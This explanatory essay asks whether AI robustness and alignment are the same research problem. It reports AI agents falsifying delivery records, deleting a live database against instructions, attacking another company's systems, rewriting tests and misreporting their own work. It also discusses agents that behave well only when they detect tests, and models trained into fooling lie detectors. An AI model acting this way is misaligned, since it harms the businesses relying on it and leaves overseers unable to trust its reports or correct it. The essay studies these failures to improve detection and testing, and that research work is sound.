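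## Whether robustness and alignment are the same research problem

Researchers disagree about how far robustness and alignment are the same problem. Robustness research deals mostly with mistakes, such as when an invoice agent misreads a number while trying to pay the right supplier. An agent that is only trying to empty its queue may instead record a delivery check it never made, and alignment research deals mostly with behaviour of this kind. If a company uses work that nobody has fully checked, it matters why an agent might go wrong, because the false record will look fine.

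### Kohli and Christiano

Kohli thinks robustness and alignment are fundamentally alike. When he spoke to Wiblin and Harris in 2019, his team at DeepMind worked on failures of current systems, while a sister team worked on the dangers of much more powerful ones. The teams shared techniques, and he saw both as trying to make a system's behaviour consistent with a specification. He described machine learning as a "translation service" that takes in a description of the behaviour people want and returns a system that is supposed to behave that way. He told newcomers that robustness isn't a separate speciality, because everyone in machine learning should ask whether their system generalises.

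Wiblin later put these views to Paul Christiano, and *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed that getting AI to do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable, and he liked the DeepMind team's work on worst-case testing and verification. But he distinguished a system that misunderstands what he wants from one that understands it perfectly well but isn't trying to help him get it.

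Paul Christiano considered misunderstanding what people want largely a problem of capability. To follow someone's wishes, a system has to predict what that person would be happy with, and better models make better predictions. But a better model doesn't help if the system isn't trying to do what the person wants. Christiano thought this failure to try was more likely to do lasting damage to civilisation, because it can still happen when AI understands people very well.

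As Kohli could reply, both systems violate the specification "do what Paul would be happy with", but that doesn't show a researcher how to fix either one. A clearer instruction may fix the misunderstanding, but the other system already interprets the instruction correctly.

Earlier classifications didn't draw the line in the same place. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, listed five sources of accidents:

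- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task
- work that is too expensive for people to check often
- dangerous experiments while a system is learning
- conditions that differ from those in training

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification (stating the system's purpose), robustness (keeping to that purpose when something disturbs the system) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system in use). Researchers have since built agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure that could fall under either specification or robustness.

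### The agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the researchers intended. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

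The agent's skill had carried over to the new levels, but its goal had not. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Their formal definition compares two explanations of what the agent did in the new levels, a record they call τ. One is that it was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was a mechanism pursuing nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when:

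- the agent earns a low reward in the new conditions, and
- on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), meaning that the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better.

They could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world. In CoinRun they had to infer the goal from behaviour, and they ran extra experiments to check that the agent was heading right rather than looking for the wall at the end of the level.

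Other games gave similar results. When an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned points for opening chests, which each needed a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

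The remedy supports Kohli's view, because more varied training is a standard way to make a system robust, and here it also corrected the agent's goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) claims to have corrected the goal without any reward in the new levels, though the agent kept learning in them.

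But somebody had to think of moving the coin. Suppose the invoice agent trains on old invoices that all show the supplier's registered bank account. The goals "pay the account on the register" and "pay the account on the invoice" then earn the same score in training, but they lead to different payments when a thief sends an invoice with his own account on it. A developer who foresees this can add a few such invoices to the training data. For a general agent, nobody has a list of all the different goals that earn the same score in training.

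In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, says that a correct reward doesn't ensure that the trained network will pursue that reward. He considers this one of the few conceptual arguments in the field that should change people's minds. Still, CoinRun is not yet the case that worries Christiano, in which an agent understands what people want and disregards it. The CoinRun agent didn't know that anyone wanted the coin.

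### Competent at the wrong thing

An agent's competence and its goal can fail separately, so the invoice agent could behave in four ways when it meets a new kind of invoice:

| | It copes with the new invoice | The new invoice confuses it |
|---|---|---|
| It is trying to pay what the company owes | It pays correctly | It misreads the total and pays too much |
| It is only trying to empty its queue | It invents a delivery record and pays | It gets stuck and pays nobody |

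Making the agent more robust moves it from the right-hand column to the left. That helps in the top row and does harm in the bottom row, where the company would be better off with an agent that gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. (Accidents can be serious too, as PocketOS found when it lost its database.)

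OpenAI's agents showed this kind of robustness in the Hugging Face incident, where their persistence led them to attack another company's systems. A user wants the same persistence from an agent booking a difficult trip.

It is often hard to tell from a single incident which row of the table an agent belongs in. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, and this alone doesn't reveal whether it had lost track of the order or disregarded it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a way to find out by replaying the failure with changes:

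1. Repeat the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the agent now behaves well, it had lost track of the instruction.
2. Otherwise, offer it a way to ask for more information. If it asks and then behaves well, its mistake was not checking.
3. If it still does the harmful thing, the fault probably lies in its values.

The post predicts that most failures would disappear in the first two steps, which would make them robustness problems. It offers no results, so the prediction is a guess, though the experiment would be easy to run on agents that fail in a sandbox. One weakness is that repeating an instruction may also alert the agent that somebody is watching, and it might behave well for that reason.

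### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the split on a larger scale. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

- error = bias² + variance
- incoherence = variance ÷ error

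Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. The steady and erratic agents from the discussion of pass^k both succeed 80% of the time. If each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, the steady agent's incoherence is 0%, because it always fails the same 20 tasks and all its error is bias. The erratic agent's average error is 0.2 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%.

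The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software, and responded to questions about safety, such as whether they would mind being switched off. The main finding was that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

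Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, but that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

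Averaging several answers roughly halved the variance each time the number of answers doubled. This works well for exam questions but poorly for agents, which usually can't undo a payment and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, much of what people fear from misaligned AI would be closer to a robustness problem.

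### Objections to the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors are random would score close to 100% on incoherence, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0%. RobertM also says that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and often less so.

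The most important objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. An agent that always fails the same 20 tasks may not know how to do them, rather than have a different goal. The experiments mostly used questions with right answers, where a consistent mistake is more likely to come from ignorance than from a hidden goal.

Members of Hägele's team replied in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. They accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing, especially the accompanying blog post, had overstated what the results imply for alignment. They revised the post. But they maintained that the link with task length was extremely robust, and denied that they had ignored deceptive models. They argued that a schemer would show up as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted.

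That reply works only if the schemer does the same thing in every run. Suppose an agent deliberately steals from one invoice in 100, chosen at random in each run. It handles any given invoice properly in 99% of runs, so its incoherence by the formula is 99%, and the measure would classify deliberate theft as an almost entirely random fault.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link with length as well. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers from longer runs would differ more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

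The result still seems useful for someone deploying an agent, since it is another reason to expect erratic behaviour on long tasks. It is much weaker evidence about motives. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective. They expect bias to dominate where such flaws exist, so they think their findings make research on reward hacking more important.

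Such flaws now seem to be common. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview from late 2025, Adam Gleave said he had hoped that several problems people predicted a decade earlier wouldn't appear. Models now cheat on the tests meant to check their code, and they sometimes deceive and scheme, though this may take some prompting. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonest reports of its own work are a more recent example. A coding agent that always rewrites the tests would look perfectly reliable to anyone who judges it by those tests.

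### An agent that behaves well only during tests

An agent that misreads numbers because it is clumsy will do so whether or not it is being tested, but an agent with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well in tests, and current models can often recognise when they are being tested.

Suppose the agent makes wrongful payments at a rate f when it thinks nobody is testing it, and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share t of the tests, the tester will measure:

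- measured failure rate = (1 − t) × f

The company's 300,000 clean invoices put the measured rate below one in 100,000. If the agent recognises 99% of tests as tests, f could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the clean record places no limit on f, and testing more invoices wouldn't change that.

Searching for worst cases has the same difficulty, because anything that convinces the agent it is unobserved may trigger the failure. Real invoices are better tests than artificial ones, but an agent that knows a clerk checks every payment can wait until the checks stop. The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of payments indefinitely. As long as the agent can't tell which payments will be checked, the sample again gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. This works against theft that an auditor can recognise afterwards, but not against a single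 irreversible act.

Gleave suggests testing what an agent could do instead of guessing what it intends. Developers can train a copy of the agent to be somewhat adversarial and see whether it gets past their checks. If the copy tries hard and fails, they have some reason to trust the checks even if the original is scheming. They can also rerun a suspicious job from slightly different starting points and compare the agent's accounts, much as police question suspects separately. Both methods assume the worst about the agent, as a security engineer would.

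### Tools that serve both fields

Christiano named three approaches to preventing catastrophic failures in situations that training didn't cover: adversarial training and testing, verification, and interpretability. He thought they mattered for both near-term and long-term problems. Redwood, a safety group, built its story classifier as an experiment in reliability, so that work already belonged to both alignment and robustness research.

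The tools don't work equally well for robustness and alignment, though. Adversarial training can miss failures of any kind, but when the failure is deception, it may also teach the model to hide the deception better.

Gleave's group, FAR.AI, studied this by training models against lie detectors, which are other models used to recognise deception. Some setups made the models much more honest, but others taught them to fool the detector, so the training made things worse while appearing to work. The outcome depended on technical choices such as whether the model learned from its own attempts and how far it could drift from its earlier behaviour. Early results suggested that larger models weren't necessarily harder to catch and that larger detectors were more accurate, but Gleave said this needed more data.

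A model that learns to fool a detector used in its training is somewhat like KataGo, which lost to new attacks after its developers had trained it against the old ones. However, any tester could find KataGo's remaining flaws, while people who rely on the fooled detector will miss the model's fault. Gleave therefore recommends keeping a separate, more rigorous evaluation that is not used in training.

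Verification avoids this problem because a proof about the guard holds whether the agent is clumsy or scheming, but nobody can write "is trying to help" as a property to prove. Interpretability may eventually be the most useful tool for telling the two agents apart, since researchers use it to look for causes inside the network. Gleave suggests comparing a model's internals before and after training to see what changed. He doesn't think any current method works well on a model that is already very deceptive when this training begins, though he sees reasons to doubt that the initial training on text would produce such a model.

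### Failures that customers notice

If the two fields share so many tools, companies may solve both problems while making products people want to buy. Gleave gave this idea some weight in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (August 2019). He expected many commercial applications to require progress on safety, and thought most useful safety research came from people who had never heard of the field. He put the chance that AI safety would almost certainly be solved by default at 20–30%, and the chance that it was extremely hard at about 10%. He thought extra work might make a difference in the cases between these two extremes.

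He estimated a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm if there were no dedicated safety movement. He also thought AI researchers would neglect reliability until they came under strong commercial or outside pressure.

Shah's 2023 account supports the hopeful part. He said that making models do good things and not bad ones had become "sort of the bottleneck" to useful products. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, so companies pay for some alignment research as well as for robustness.

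Customers pay to fix the failures they notice and suffer from. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the company sees it on its bank statement and complains, but nobody complains if the agent reports delivery checks it never made and the goods happen to have arrived. Failures may also harm someone who isn't the customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests.

Rare failures pose a similar problem even without a hidden goal. If a flaw would make every copy of an agent fail on the same day, once in 20 years, no one would complain about it until that day. So some robustness research is neglected, while some alignment research is well funded.

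By late 2025 Gleave was describing the industry's approach as "just-in-time safety", meaning that developers could see for some time that their models were about to become dangerous in some respect, but did little to build a defence until the danger was imminent. He saw too little willingness to give up much performance for safety, though he thought some large companies and safety-critical industries might pay for more reliable models. He was still fairly optimistic, because simple methods had worked surprisingly well and he saw no technical problem that looked insurmountable. He worried about a small safety margin combined with behaviour nobody had predicted. Developers can rely on fixing problems as they appear only if the early failures are visible and not catastrophic.

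For research meant to have long-term benefit, Christiano preferred problems that developers can leave unsolved and still make money. He thought the effects of speeding up all AI work equally would roughly cancel out, because the dangers would arrive sooner along with the solutions. Suppose customers are complaining about a fault and the developer will fix it within six months. A charity that pays for the fix today gets it at most six months sooner. If nobody can see the fault, the developer may never fix it, and the charity's work could determine whether anyone does.

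On this reasoning, charities and governments should leave most work on misread invoices and broken buttons to the companies that sell agents. Their money would do more good if it funded research on detecting deception, on when training teaches a model to hide a fault, and on rare failures that would affect many users at once. They could also pay for tests that developers can't train on. A developer has little commercial reason to look for a fault that its customers can't see, especially if finding it would delay a release.
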